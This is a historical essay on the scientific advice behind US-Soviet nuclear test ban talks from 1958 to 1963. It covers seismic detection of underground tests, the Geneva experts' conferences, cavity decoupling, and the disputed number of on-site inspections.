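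Underground tests were the hardest to identify because their shock waves look like those of earthquakes. The Soviet Union and China had about 2,500 earth disturbances a year above a certain size. With about 45 well-placed seismic stations, experts could show that 88% of these disturbances were earthquakes. They could not tell from the instruments whether the other 12%, about 300 a year, were earthquakes or bombs. Above a larger size threshold, only about 35 a year would remain in doubt. To settle a case, a team would have to visit the area, find the exact spot and drill for radioactive material.

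The group warned that even these figures could mislead, because they described the strength of the signal rather than of the bomb, and nobody knew enough about how the two were related. A bomb in softer ground might send out a much weaker signal than the American underground test Rainier had. The group wrote that the United States would need to explode more bombs underground to find out.

It also considered what the United States would have to reveal if it discussed such a system with other countries. The United States could explain a good deal without revealing weapons secrets, but would have to disclose detection methods that were still classified. Officials need this kind of advice before agreeing to a meeting of experts, and only people who knew the secrets could have given it.

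The CIA's representative thought far fewer stations would be enough, because a good chance of getting caught would deter a government considering a series of secret tests. The group could not agree on whether a ban would help or harm the United States militarily, and said it hadn't had time to study the matter properly.

The people who might have challenged the report had even less time. The council's staff circulated it on 28 March, limiting the copies because of its "sensitivity" (National Security Council, *Technical Feasibility of Cessation of Nuclear Testing*, 1958), and the council discussed it on 3 April. The Department of Defense complained that it had been unable to make the comparison the group had recommended, of the effects on each weapon system. No one outside the executive branch could comment. Even the declassified text leaves out most of the explosion sizes, so readers today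 can see that 300 disturbances would remain unexplained but not how large a bomb each might have been.

The timing mattered because the Soviet Union had just announced that it was stopping its own tests. On 4 April, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower urging him to do the same. Eisenhower now had an option besides accepting or refusing. A few days later, Eisenhower (1958) replied in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, asking "Why should we not at once put our technicians to work" on the controls that a disarmament agreement would need. The Bethe panel had not recommended this or any other policy, but it had told him that a monitoring system was possible, that the main doubts were about facts scientists could study, and that American experts could discuss them without revealing how to build a bomb. The invitation led to the Geneva conference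 of experts that summer.

The journalist Saville Davis gave an early account of how this happened in *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the American scholarly journal *Daedalus*. He wrote that Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had relied for scientific advice on Lewis Strauss, the AEC chairman, who opposed a test ban. Killian arrived in late 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and brought in scientists who could check what the AEC and the Pentagon told the president. Dulles admitted that the earlier advice had been poor.

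Davis added that Killian's scientists pressed for direct talks with Soviet experts, and that Dulles drafted the letter at home one Sunday without consulting other departments. An *Editorial Note* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official documentary history, records that a draft went to London, where the British prime minister made small changes. Davis clearly sympathised with Killian's group and named the wrong Soviet leader as the recipient, so his finer details call for some caution. But his main point fits the documents: a second group of cleared scientists changed what the president believed was possible, without any public debate.

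### Officials' complaints about their own preparation

The scientists who had supplied this advice were not satisfied with it. Two conferences were held in Geneva in 1958, one on detecting tests and one on preventing surprise attacks. Afterward, Killian sent Christian Herter of the State Department a memorandum from the President's Science Advisory Committee (*Letter From Killian to Herter*). The committee's members wrote that relying on temporary groups to prepare for each conference was "to our national disadvantage". They also thought that a study run by a single department would "necessarily" be slanted.

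The committee gave examples of problems nobody had worked out. Inspectors sent to warn of a surprise attack would also learn where the other side kept its forces, which might help an attacker more than the warning helped the defender. Coe and Vaynman built their theory of arms control on the same problem 60 years later. A full inspection system might need tens of thousands of people, so the committee suggested looking into random checks, as factories do with their products. It also asked whether inspection without any arms cuts was as bad for the Soviet Union as Soviet delegates said. If so, American officials needed to decide whether to keep proposing it.

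The committee recommended a permanent organisation with a full-time director, its own staff and budget, and a board of consultants. The organisation would have paid universities and companies for research and brought officials and outsiders together for conferences lasting up to a summer. Its work would still have been largely closed, but it would have continued between negotiations, and no single department would have controlled it.

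Before a ten-nation disarmament conference due in March 1960, the State and Defense Departments sponsored a study led by Charles Coolidge. He concluded that the United States should first strengthen its forces, even at substantial cost, and for the moment negotiate only modest steps, such as a ban on putting weapons of mass destruction into orbit. He expected that within about two years the Soviet Union would have enough long-range missiles to destroy most American bombers and the main American cities in a surprise attack.

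Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates answered coolly, writing in *Letter From Gates to Herter* that American strategic forces were well ahead of the Soviet Union's and that existing plans already covered what Coolidge wanted. Handwritten notes filed with the letter outline a further memorandum in which Gates would say that the study did not answer its assigned question and that he disagreed with its conclusions. The notes also include a proposal to pass the study to the American negotiator as an "advisory study". According to a draft press statement, the State Department would not release the study's contents. The Defense Department meant to reject the study, and with the conference only weeks away, negotiators had little time to get another.

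### Arms control research in public

The *Daedalus* issue appeared that autumn, with more than 20 essays on subjects such as inspection methods, limited war and the inclusion of China. Its contributors disagreed openly. Edward Teller, a leading opponent of a test ban, wrote on openness, and the psychologist Erich Fromm argued that the United States should disarm first, without waiting for an agreement. The journal's editor, Gerald Holton, wrote that nobody could have put together a collection of this quality even a year earlier.

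Jerome Wiesner, who introduced the issue and sat on the president's science committee, did not think secrecy explained the delay. He pointed out that secret military information reached newspapers and technical journals all the time, and that the classified literature had little on arms control either. In his view, the subject had no literature because hardly anyone had done the research. Secrecy may still have discouraged that research, since few people will join a field if those best placed to start it can't publish in it. Davis observed in the same issue that scientists with access to secrets felt unable to speak freely, while those without access could not keep up with the details.

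The new public work also owed a lot to classified government work. Most of the authors had advised or worked for the government. They discussed their drafts at a private conference in May 1960 with about 40 other people, including Harold Brown and Herbert Scoville, who had both served on the Bethe panel. But a senator, a student or a Soviet scientist could read and dispute the published argument, and Holton arranged for foreign commentators to reply in the next issue.

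### Arguments for and against closed studies

The case for secrecy is strongest for questions whose answers depend on secret data. In 1958 no outsider could have told Eisenhower how well the United States detected Soviet explosions, because the detection network was classified. But this argument covers fewer questions than officials tend to claim. Anyone can use invented numbers to study whether random inspections deter cheating, or how a small violation differs from a dangerous one, and *Daedalus* published a good deal of this work.

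Privacy also lets people change their minds. Oppenheimer's panel could ask whether the bomb kept the peace, and then argue the opposite, because no newspaper would report either view as its position. In Stasavage's model, negotiators take a hard line when their own side is watching, which suggests that the panel might have been less flexible in public. But this only justifies keeping the discussions private. The Acheson-Lilienthal board deliberated in private and still published its reasoning.

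Critics of closed studies worry that the sponsor will get the answer it wants. Eisenhower's dependence on Strauss shows that this can happen, and the Bethe panel's mixed membership shows one way to prevent it. The panel's CIA member could disagree in writing because he didn't work for the Air Force or the AEC. The members of the 1952 and 1960 studies, however, were independent enough to give their sponsors unwelcome advice. The sponsors set it aside, which was easy because so few people knew what it was.

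A secret report's mistakes may also go unnoticed because few people read it. Within months of the first Geneva conference, Killian had to announce that the estimates for telling underground explosions from earthquakes had been too optimistic. Davis blamed this partly on unequal resources, because the AEC could pay for research to show that detection was difficult, while Killian's group had none of its own. If the estimates had been published, earthquake experts outside the government could have pointed out how little was known before negotiators relied on them. Publication alone would not have prevented the error, since the missing evidence had to come from new explosions. Coolidge's report also wrongly predicted a Soviet lead in missiles, and the public, which was worrying about the same supposed "missile gap", could not see Gates's answer to him.

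Secrecy can also damage relations with the people who must approve an agreement. Senator Hubert Humphrey, who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on disarmament, complained in *Daedalus* that the White House had refused to share its inspection task forces' studies with Congress, including material that was not highly classified. The Senate would have to vote on any treaty based on that work. If officials feared a leak, they could have shown the studies to a few senators in a closed session, which would have kept the studies from the Soviet Union just as well.

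## Joint technical conferences before political talks

The leading example of a joint technical conference is the Conference of Experts, which followed Eisenhower's invitation to Khrushchev. In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to determine whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that it was possible and described a system for doing it. Less than five months later, American officials told the Soviet Union that the conference's findings on underground tests were wrong.

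### Two readings of one invitation

Khrushchev turned down Eisenhower's first proposal for technical talks, in early April 1958, because he considered a test ban a political question, not a scientific one. Eisenhower tried again on 28 April, calling technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the science behind attempts at a comprehensive test ban treaty (CTBT), reports that the two governments understood the purpose of the talks differently. Soviet officials thought the experts would deal with formalities before a treaty that was bound to follow. American officials thought they would find out whether a treaty was feasible at all.

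The Americans had not settled the matter among themselves either. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, drew on interviews with Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved. They found that the State Department drafted and sent the letter without consulting the Defense Department or the AEC, and that nobody thought through what to do if Khrushchev accepted. He accepted on 9 May, which surprised most of the Americans involved. The Soviet government then insisted that agreement among the experts would commit everyone to stop testing, and the United States insisted it would not. The two governments had not resolved this when the conference opened on 1 July.

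### Scientists with a political question to answer

James Fisk, a physicist and vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, led a delegation from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. Officials tried to balance the American members by including Robert Bacher, a moderate supporter of a test ban, and Ernest Lawrence, an opponent. Strauss, the AEC chairman, had first suggested Teller, but met so much resistance that he proposed Lawrence instead. Lawrence fell ill during the conference, but advisers from the Livermore weapons laboratory kept in touch with Teller by cable and telephone.

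The State Department sent only three fairly junior officers, as advisers. The Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov, included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but Jacobson and Stein report that he obviously played a crucial part in deciding the Eastern position.

Dulles told the American experts to treat their task as purely scientific, and said he did not expect them to need political guidance. But any monitoring system would miss some explosions, and nobody in Washington had decided how large an explosion the United States could tolerate going undetected. That depended on what the Soviet Union could learn from a small secret test and how much risk American leaders would accept. Physicists had no special authority to judge either question. Several scientists had urged the administration to choose a figure, but it did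 not, so the delegates had to choose one in Geneva.

The delegates had about five weeks to prepare, and several spent part of that time learning enough of each other's subjects to follow the discussion. One of their few political instructions was that the system must cover China, because the Soviet Union might otherwise test there in secret. But the United States did not recognise China's government, so the delegates were not allowed to mention the country and had to ask for a "worldwide" system.

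### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The two sides spent the first two days arguing about the agenda. The Soviet delegates wanted the West to agree in advance that testing should stop if the conference succeeded. Scoville, one of the Western advisers, writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that the Soviet delegates asked for a day's delay, evidently to get instructions, and then gave way. It probably helped that the American embassy in Moscow had already sent the Soviet government a list of technical topics.

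The experts found explosions in the air and the sea fairly easy to detect, because these produce sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. But they disagreed about how far away instruments could detect the sound. The Soviet delegates presented theoretical estimates. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 measurements from real tests and showed that the true distances were much shorter. The Soviet side accepted the Western figures with small changes.

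The delegates took several weeks to agree on collecting debris by aircraft. The Soviet delegates said that samples taken on the ground were enough, but could not support this with data, and Scoville thought their real concern was spying. The Soviet side eventually agreed to flights over a country's territory in that country's own aircraft, with foreign observers on board. The Western side was also embarrassed when an American scientist cited an explosion that had given off no radio signal as proof that a tester could block the signal, and then had to admit that the explosion had taken place 75 feet underground.

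The earth traps the debris from a deep underground explosion, so only seismic waves reach distant instruments. To tell explosions from earthquakes, the experts relied on one test, the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, and the ground should first move down at some stations. A clear downward first movement at any station would therefore rule out an explosion. To use this test, the experts wanted at least five stations, well placed around the event, to record a strong signal.

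They had very little evidence on how well this would work. The only contained underground nuclear explosion so far was Rainier, an American test in September 1957 with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT). The AEC had damaged its credibility by announcing that no instrument more than 250 miles away had detected the test. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to about 2,300 miles because of a recording in Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that this recording was not very convincing, since it showed many other signals of similar size that day.

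### The agreed control system

The experts first tried, at Soviet insistence, to design a system that could identify explosions as small as 1 kiloton. Western scientists calculated that this would take about 650 control posts worldwide. The Soviet delegates proposed 100 to 110, and then suggested adding existing earthquake stations. The Western side objected that a government could make an explosion look like an earthquake by swapping a few wires at one of its own stations.

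The Western delegation then suggested a threshold of 5 kilotons. It estimated that this would take 160 to 170 posts on land, while the Soviet design needed 130. The British physicist William Penney drew up the larger version, and the Soviet delegates accepted it shortly before the conference ended. So the threshold seems to have come from a search for a number of posts that both sides could accept, and nobody had shown that secret tests became dangerous at 5 kilotons.

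The final plan added about 10 ships to the land posts. The land posts would be about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake regions and farther apart elsewhere, and each would have about 30 specialists and supporting staff. The Soviet Union would have 15 to 20 of these posts.

The experts expected this system to detect and identify explosions down to 1 kiloton everywhere except underground. It would correctly identify 90% of earthquakes equivalent to a 5-kiloton underground explosion, leaving 20 to 100 events of that size each year that might be either earthquakes or explosions. It would detect underground explosions of 1 kiloton, but could tell only a small percentage of them from earthquakes.

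As in the Bethe panel's plan, inspectors would visit the sites of unidentified events. They would search 40 to 80 square miles, according to *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The experts did not settle who could send the inspectors. The West wanted inspections of all suspicious events, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

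The experts' report was soon public, unlike the Bethe panel's findings. N.Z. Press Association's *Geneva Report* described its main recommendations on 30 August. Eisenhower had already acted on it on 22 August, when he offered to start treaty negotiations on 31 October and to stop testing for a year from that date if the Soviet Union did too. He told the congressional committee on atomic energy about the offer only the day before, too late for its members to change anything. All three nuclear powers hurried to test before the deadline, and the Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November. An unpoliced moratorium then began and lasted almost three years.

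### New data from Nevada

Hardtack II, the last American test series before the moratorium, included several underground explosions in Nevada. Two of them, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at about 19, produced enough data to check the experts' assumptions.

The results were discouraging. The strongest part of the signal was only about 60% as large as scientists had expected based on Rainier. The first movement of the ground was also weaker relative to the rest of the signal, so it was harder to pick out from background noise. American seismologists decided that this first movement had to be three times as large as the noise, rather than twice, for a reliable reading.

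By rough arithmetic, if signals grow in proportion to yield, the weaker signal alone means that a test must be about 8 kilotons (5 ÷ 0.6), not 5, to produce a signal as strong as the experts had assumed. The stricter noise rule raises this to about 12. The fainter first movements raise it further, and the Americans concluded that the system would do at about 20 kilotons what the experts had promised at 5.

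On 30 December 1958 senior officials met to decide what to do about the new data. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that Fisk called the data much more reliable than Rainier's, but warned that further tests might raise or lower the estimates. Some reporters already knew about the results. John McCone, who had replaced Strauss at the AEC, worried about how Congress would react if the press reported them before an official announcement. Herter, who was running the State Department that day, thought publishing them before telling the Soviet Union would make it doubt American motives. The officials agreed to tell the Soviet delegation first and the public a day later, and McCone accepted the risk "for the sake of good faith with the Soviets".

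The American negotiator James Wadsworth gave Tsarapkin the news on 5 January 1959. Soon afterwards, Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, not 20 to 100, looked like 5-kiloton explosions. He estimated that 100 to 500 of these occurred in the Soviet Union and China.

### The big hole

At about the same time, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, proposed a way to hide a test. Testers normally pack a bomb tightly into rock, so the explosion crushes the rock nearby and sends out a strong seismic wave. Latter calculated that if the bomb exploded in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would be low enough for the rock to spring back without permanent damage. This would "decouple" the explosion from the ground and might make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker.

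By the formula that American seismologists used in 1959, a tightly packed explosion of 300 kilotons, 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, would have a seismic magnitude of about 6.1. In such a cavity, the same explosion would produce a signal 300 times weaker. Because magnitude scales are logarithmic, its magnitude would be about 2.5 units lower, at about 3.65, the same as for a tightly packed explosion of 1 kiloton.

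By the experts' estimates, the monitoring system probably would have detected such an explosion, although Barth writes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that it would not have. But the explosion would have been one of about 10,000 seismic events of at least that size each year, and very few of the smallest of these would have been identifiable.

Killian asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to look at both problems. It reported in March 1959 that using 100 seismometers at each post instead of 10 would make the first movements much easier to read. It also proposed unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions, which it thought could identify 98% of events equal to 1 kiloton. The panel estimated that a cavity would probably reduce an explosion's apparent size by a factor of about 10, not 300.

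With a tenfold reduction, the 300-kiloton explosion would look like 30 kilotons, which even the weakened Geneva system had a good chance of identifying. A careful cheat could still have hidden an explosion of almost 200 kilotons, because it would have looked smaller than that system's new 20-kiloton threshold. With Berkner's extra stations, the largest explosion that could be hidden would have been closer to 10 kilotons.

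Experiments with chemical explosives supported Latter's basic idea but indicated a reduction of less than 300 times. Cavities were also hard to build. In 1962 American scientists planned one for an explosion of only 100 tons, expecting to build it in a year for $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting on the cavity itself, even though they did not need to keep it secret.

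### Why the Soviet side saw bad faith

The sequence looked suspicious from Moscow. Soviet delegates had accepted monitoring flights, foreign-staffed posts and the principle of inspection in order to get an agreed report. The Americans then tested for two more months and presented data suggesting that more posts and inspections were needed. Teller had suggested the work on cavities, and the AEC was already using the new data to argue for a treaty that would exempt underground tests. Soviet officials asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade it.

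American officials were also losing interest in the treaty. In February 1959 Douglas Dillon of the State Department told a White House meeting that the United States might have avoided treaty negotiations altogether if the new data had been available earlier. He said the main aim now was to keep the Soviet Union from blaming the United States for failure (McDonnell 2023, *Working with the Adversary*). The Soviet delegates didn't know this, but their suspicion had some basis.

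It was still a poor reason to ignore the data. Anyone designing a monitoring system has to think about how a cheat would beat it, and critics had complained that the 1958 experts had not done this. Bethe, who strongly supported a test ban, and Latter, who opposed one, presented the theory to the Soviet scientists together. Bethe later wrote that the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned", since the idea implied that their country might cheat on a massive scale.

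For months the Soviet Union refused to discuss the Hardtack II results. Time reported that the Americans regretted the system they had proposed, while the Russians had embraced it as if it were their own. The United States treated the agreement from the 1958 conference as a scientific estimate, and the Soviet Union treated it as a negotiated deal.

### The same data, two answers

Soviet scientists finally agreed to examine the new data in November 1959, at Technical Working Group II. They first objected that the American seismometers did not match the specification in the 1958 report. Fisk replied that no existing seismometer did, including the Soviet ones.

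They then disagreed about which measurements to count. Seismic waves are weak at distances of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, where the structure of the earth spreads them out. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko left out readings from this "shadow zone" and from two Californian stations with unusually low results, while the Americans used all the readings. For Blanca, the Americans got an average magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviet side got 5.1.

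The two delegations fitted different lines to the results to relate an explosion's magnitude M to its yield Y in kilotons. The American formula was M = 3.65 + log Y, and the Soviet one was M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The table lists both, along with formulas that seismologists later derived from many more explosions.

| Yield | American formula, 1959 | Soviet formula, 1959 | Nevada, later formula | Main Soviet test site, later formula |
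| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

In 1959 the Americans and Soviets nearly agreed about large explosions but disagreed widely about small ones, for which they had the least evidence. This disagreement mattered because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion, while the final Soviet estimate was 3,000.

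Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed with each other about a test ban. McDonnell says that the Soviet scientists had instructions to ignore or dispute evidence for intrusive inspections. Barth, who read the transcripts, found that the Soviet scientists were trying to save the 1958 report, but he saw no proof that they didn't believe their own arguments. The data were sparse enough for an honest scientist to lean either way. The group could not write a joint conclusion, so each delegation attached its own.

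### Were the Americans right to reopen the report?

I think they were right to reopen the 1958 estimates but too confident in the figures that replaced them. The 1958 estimates rested on one small explosion, and ignoring two larger ones would have been bad science. Fisk correctly warned that the figures might still move in either direction. Romney gave Congress a wide range of figures, but even his lowest turned out to be much too high.

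Richards and Zavales compare his testimony with later knowledge. He thought that about 20,000 earthquakes a year reached magnitude 4, when the true number is about 7,500. A good network could also detect smaller events than he thought. By the early 1970s seismologists had found that almost no Soviet or Chinese earthquakes each year could be confused with a 5-kiloton explosion.

The table shows another part of the error, which was the Americans' assumption that Soviet rock would behave like the rock in Nevada. Exact comparison is risky because the magnitude scales of the time differed, but the later Nevada figures fall between those from the two 1959 formulas. At the main Soviet test site, explosions produced even stronger signals than the Soviet scientists had claimed.

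In March 1960 Soviet scientists set off 660 tons of TNT underground and reported signals as strong as those from a 5-kiloton explosion under the conditions of the Rainier test. Richards and Zavales consider this plausible. But Latter said at the time that he did not accept it, because the Soviet side had given no "confirmatory details". The claim could have helped the Soviet case if the scientists had supplied the recordings.

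Both sides had also relied on a poor test, which used the first movement of the ground. Background noise often hides that movement, so further debate over the 1958 data could not have made the test reliable. In the 1960s, too late for the negotiations, seismologists found a better test, which compares waves that travel through the earth with waves that spread along its surface. Earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions whose waves through the earth are the same size.

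In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted that limit on condition that all smaller tests also stopped, without policing. The two governments were still arguing about control posts and inspections when the Soviet Union ended the moratorium by openly resuming testing on 1 September 1961, with a series it had obviously been preparing for some time. Scoville had predicted in 1958 that it would sooner abandon a moratorium openly than risk being caught cheating, and the experts' system could not have prevented that even if it had been built.

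After a further dispute about the number of inspections, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground. The experts' findings on atmospheric and underwater tests had held up.

### The Surprise Attack Conference

The second Geneva conference, on preventing surprise attacks, met in November and December 1958. The delegations never agreed on an agenda and produced no joint findings.

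The Americans had done a good deal of secret work, so a lack of preparation on their part is not a full explanation. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), whose members included General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force, finished a top-secret study in August. The study drew on a technical panel of scientists, papers by the State Department and the CIA, and briefings from military leaders.

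The study group concluded that inspectors who only watched and reported could do little about a massive missile attack. Missiles gave too little warning, and signs of an imminent strike would become harder to interpret. Limits on the size and readiness of forces looked more promising. But the United States had defined the conference as a study of "technical aspects" and had generally treated the subject as a matter of inspection. The group warned that talks confined to inspection were unlikely to deal with the threat. It also saw strong signs that the United States would learn more than the Soviet Union if each had equal access to the other's territory.

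Soviet proposals, by contrast, had focused on limiting arms and bomber flights and on closing American bases abroad. American officials had not decided which limits they could accept, and the study group said these officials needed a clear policy before the meeting. The group also recommended sending the Soviet government an outline of topics in advance, since this seemed to have helped the test-detection talks. But Jacobson and Stein write that by the time the conference met, the two governments were "hopelessly at odds" about what kind of meeting it was.

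A shared list of topics might have avoided some confusion, but I doubt it would have saved the second conference. At the first, both sides at least wanted to know whether an explosion had taken place. At the second, discussing only inspection would have favoured the United States, and discussing bases and bombers would have favoured the Soviet Union. The American group had seen much of this problem in August, but its secret report could not give the two governments a question they both wanted their experts to answer.

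### The scientific committee of 1946

Scientists from rival governments had agreed 12 years earlier on a narrower question, whether controlling atomic energy was technically possible. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission put the question to a committee of scientists, including Americans and Soviets, in 1946, while diplomats argued about the Baruch Plan. The scientists worked largely from public information, and in September they agreed that they had found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible.

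Open information made agreement easier because no member had to reveal a secret or trust figures that only a rival could check. But the committee also agreed because it left out the hardest questions: who should own a uranium mine, who could enter a Soviet factory and when the United States should give up its bombs. Its finding committed governments to almost nothing, and the negotiations still failed.

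### What experts can and cannot settle

In 1958 the experts did best where they could compare a claim with records of real events. More than 200 measurements settled the argument about sound waves overnight. For the argument about earthquakes they had only one underground test, which was not enough to settle it, so the delegates relied on theories and assumptions that suited their governments. More data might have helped, but in 1959 the two sides did not even agree on which readings to use.

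Other disputes that looked technical required a political judgment. A seismologist can estimate how many 5-kiloton explosions a network would miss, but whether that number is acceptable depends on what a government fears and what it hopes to gain from the treaty. If leaders leave this judgment to their experts, as Dulles did, they can easily reject the answer later. If American leaders had made it beforehand, their delegates would at least have known how much precision they needed.

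Better science does not always remove the disagreement either. In 1965 the United States suggested new technical discussions because detection had improved. A Soviet representative refused, saying the obstacles were political, not scientific, according to an official history by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968). American military chiefs still did not believe anyone could verify a ban on underground tests.

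Experts also need a way to change their minds without appearing to break an agreement. The 1958 delegates wrote that each of the main detection methods would probably improve, but they seem not to have agreed on a procedure in case one turned out to be worse than expected.

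## Unofficial contacts between American and Soviet scientists

The best-known unofficial meetings between American and Soviet scientists were the Pugwash conferences. The first took place in July 1957 at the home of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, according to *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962).

### From a private meeting to a policy

An idea from such a meeting can become policy only if the scientists trust each other's technical judgement and have enough privacy to try out proposals they may later drop. One of them then has to reach a leader, or somebody the leader listens to. Officials then have to test the idea, decide what they want from it and propose it to the other government in a form that commits their own. The idea can fail or change at any of these points.

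The Soviet scientist Mikhail Millionshchikov thought Pugwash was useful mainly for its links to officials. In a 1972 draft report for the Soviet Academy of Sciences, he wrote that people "who know the problems well" talked there and could then inform the responsible government bodies. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes the report and adds that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with other groups. But some American experts later went into government. Jerome Wiesner, McGeorge Bundy and Henry Kissinger, who were members of an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT around 1960, all went on to work in the White House.

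"Unofficial" also meant something different in each country. Senior Soviet scientists worked for state institutes and generally needed approval for projects with foreigners, so an American could reasonably guess that a Soviet proposal had some official support. Soviet scientists could easily be wrong if they guessed the same about an American proposal.

### The sealed stations

In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of two or three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, saying that each country's own instruments were enough. At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists published a proposal to get around this deadlock. One of the Soviet signers was Riznichenko, the seismologist who had argued with the Americans over the Nevada data in 1959.

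The scientists proposed sealed seismic stations inside each country that would record automatically, without staff. Diplomats soon called these "black boxes". A government would find it harder to tamper with a sealed station than with one its own technicians ran. The scientists wrote that an international commission with the data from these stations would "need to request very few on-site inspections", but they did not give a number.

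American officials raised the idea privately with the Soviet side that autumn, and Soviet delegates proposed it at the disarmament conference in Geneva on 3 December. A week later they named three sites and agreed that foreigners could help deliver and replace the equipment. For the previous year, the Soviet government had been unwilling to let in any foreigners to monitor a test ban.

But the Soviet delegates now said that the stations would make inspections unnecessary, which the scientists had not claimed. According to Hansard (1962), the record of the British Parliament, the British government replied that the stations could not identify every seismic event, so some inspections would still be needed. The Soviet sites also lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes. President John F. Kennedy pointed out that stations there would help detect events but would do less to show which ones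 were earthquakes.

### How many inspections?

On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He said the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, on 30 October that two to four would be enough. In his reply of 28 December, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, which he released in January, Kennedy (1963) said the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. He also stressed that the Americans who signed the Pugwash statement had spoken as individuals and that none was a seismologist.

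Four conversations lay behind this dispute, and the speakers had different amounts of authority.

| Date in 1962 | Who spoke | In what capacity | American account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | American scientists to Soviet scientists at Pugwash | As private individuals | Some thought the West would be satisfied with very few inspections. |
| Late October | Wiesner to Yevgeni Fedorov | Informally, although Wiesner was Kennedy's science adviser | If Moscow accepted a small number, Washington could reduce its demand, which was then at least 12. |
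| 30 October | Dean to Kuznetsov | As government representatives | Washington had a small number in mind, but not two or three. |
| 7 November | Dean to Kuznetsov | As government representatives | Washington wanted a number nearer to eight or ten. |

Fedorov had led the Soviet delegation at Geneva in 1958 and was a friend of Wiesner's from Pugwash. Soviet delegates later said Wiesner had told Fedorov that two or three inspections would open the way to a treaty. Wiesner had only meant to get the negotiations moving again. American delegates firmly denied the Soviet account of Dean's talks but never denied the account of Wiesner's. Some American officials conceded that the Soviets might have honestly misunderstood.

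Wiesner reportedly gave the same figure, two or three, in a second conversation. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, visited Khrushchev in December 1962 and described the trip to Secretary of State Dean Rusk. According to Rusk's note, published as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, a Soviet contact named Zhukov said that Wiesner had given him that figure and that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked". This is Rusk's record of Cousins's memory of Zhukov's memory, so it is better evidence of Soviet resentment than of what Wiesner said.

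Dean's account also needs some caution. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) insisted that there could not "possibly be any misunderstanding", but he wrote this after the Soviet Union had accused him in Geneva, to help his own side reply. He also said that he had decided on 7 November to be specific about what "small" meant, which implies that he had not been specific before. The official American position was therefore vague in late October, when Wiesner was informally encouraging Fedorov.

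Khrushchev later told Cousins that he had assured his Council of Ministers that three inspections would get him a treaty. If so, an informal hint had become a promise by the time it reached the ministers who had to approve the offer. Wiesner and Fedorov could have prevented this by writing down what each had said and whether he had authority to say it. Formal contacts could also be unclear. In September 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy welcoming an apparent American concession on a moratorium, and the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* (1962) records Kennedy puzzling over the letter with his advisers.

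### Did the confusion prevent a full test ban?

At first the confusion probably helped, because Khrushchev might not have restored his offer if he had known Washington wanted eight to ten inspections. On the evening Kennedy replied, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, was optimistic at dinner because the two sides now differed only on the number of inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, December 28, between Dobrynin and Harriman* (1962).

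The United States lowered its demand to seven inspections in February 1963, but Khrushchev said he could not ask his colleagues for another concession after telling them that the first would be enough. Wiesner repeated this explanation in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner* (1986). He thought five would have been a good compromise and said the exact number "really didn't matter", because most of his colleagues never expected to carry out an inspection. He saw the inspections mainly as a way to answer opponents at home who would claim that the Soviet Union was cheating.

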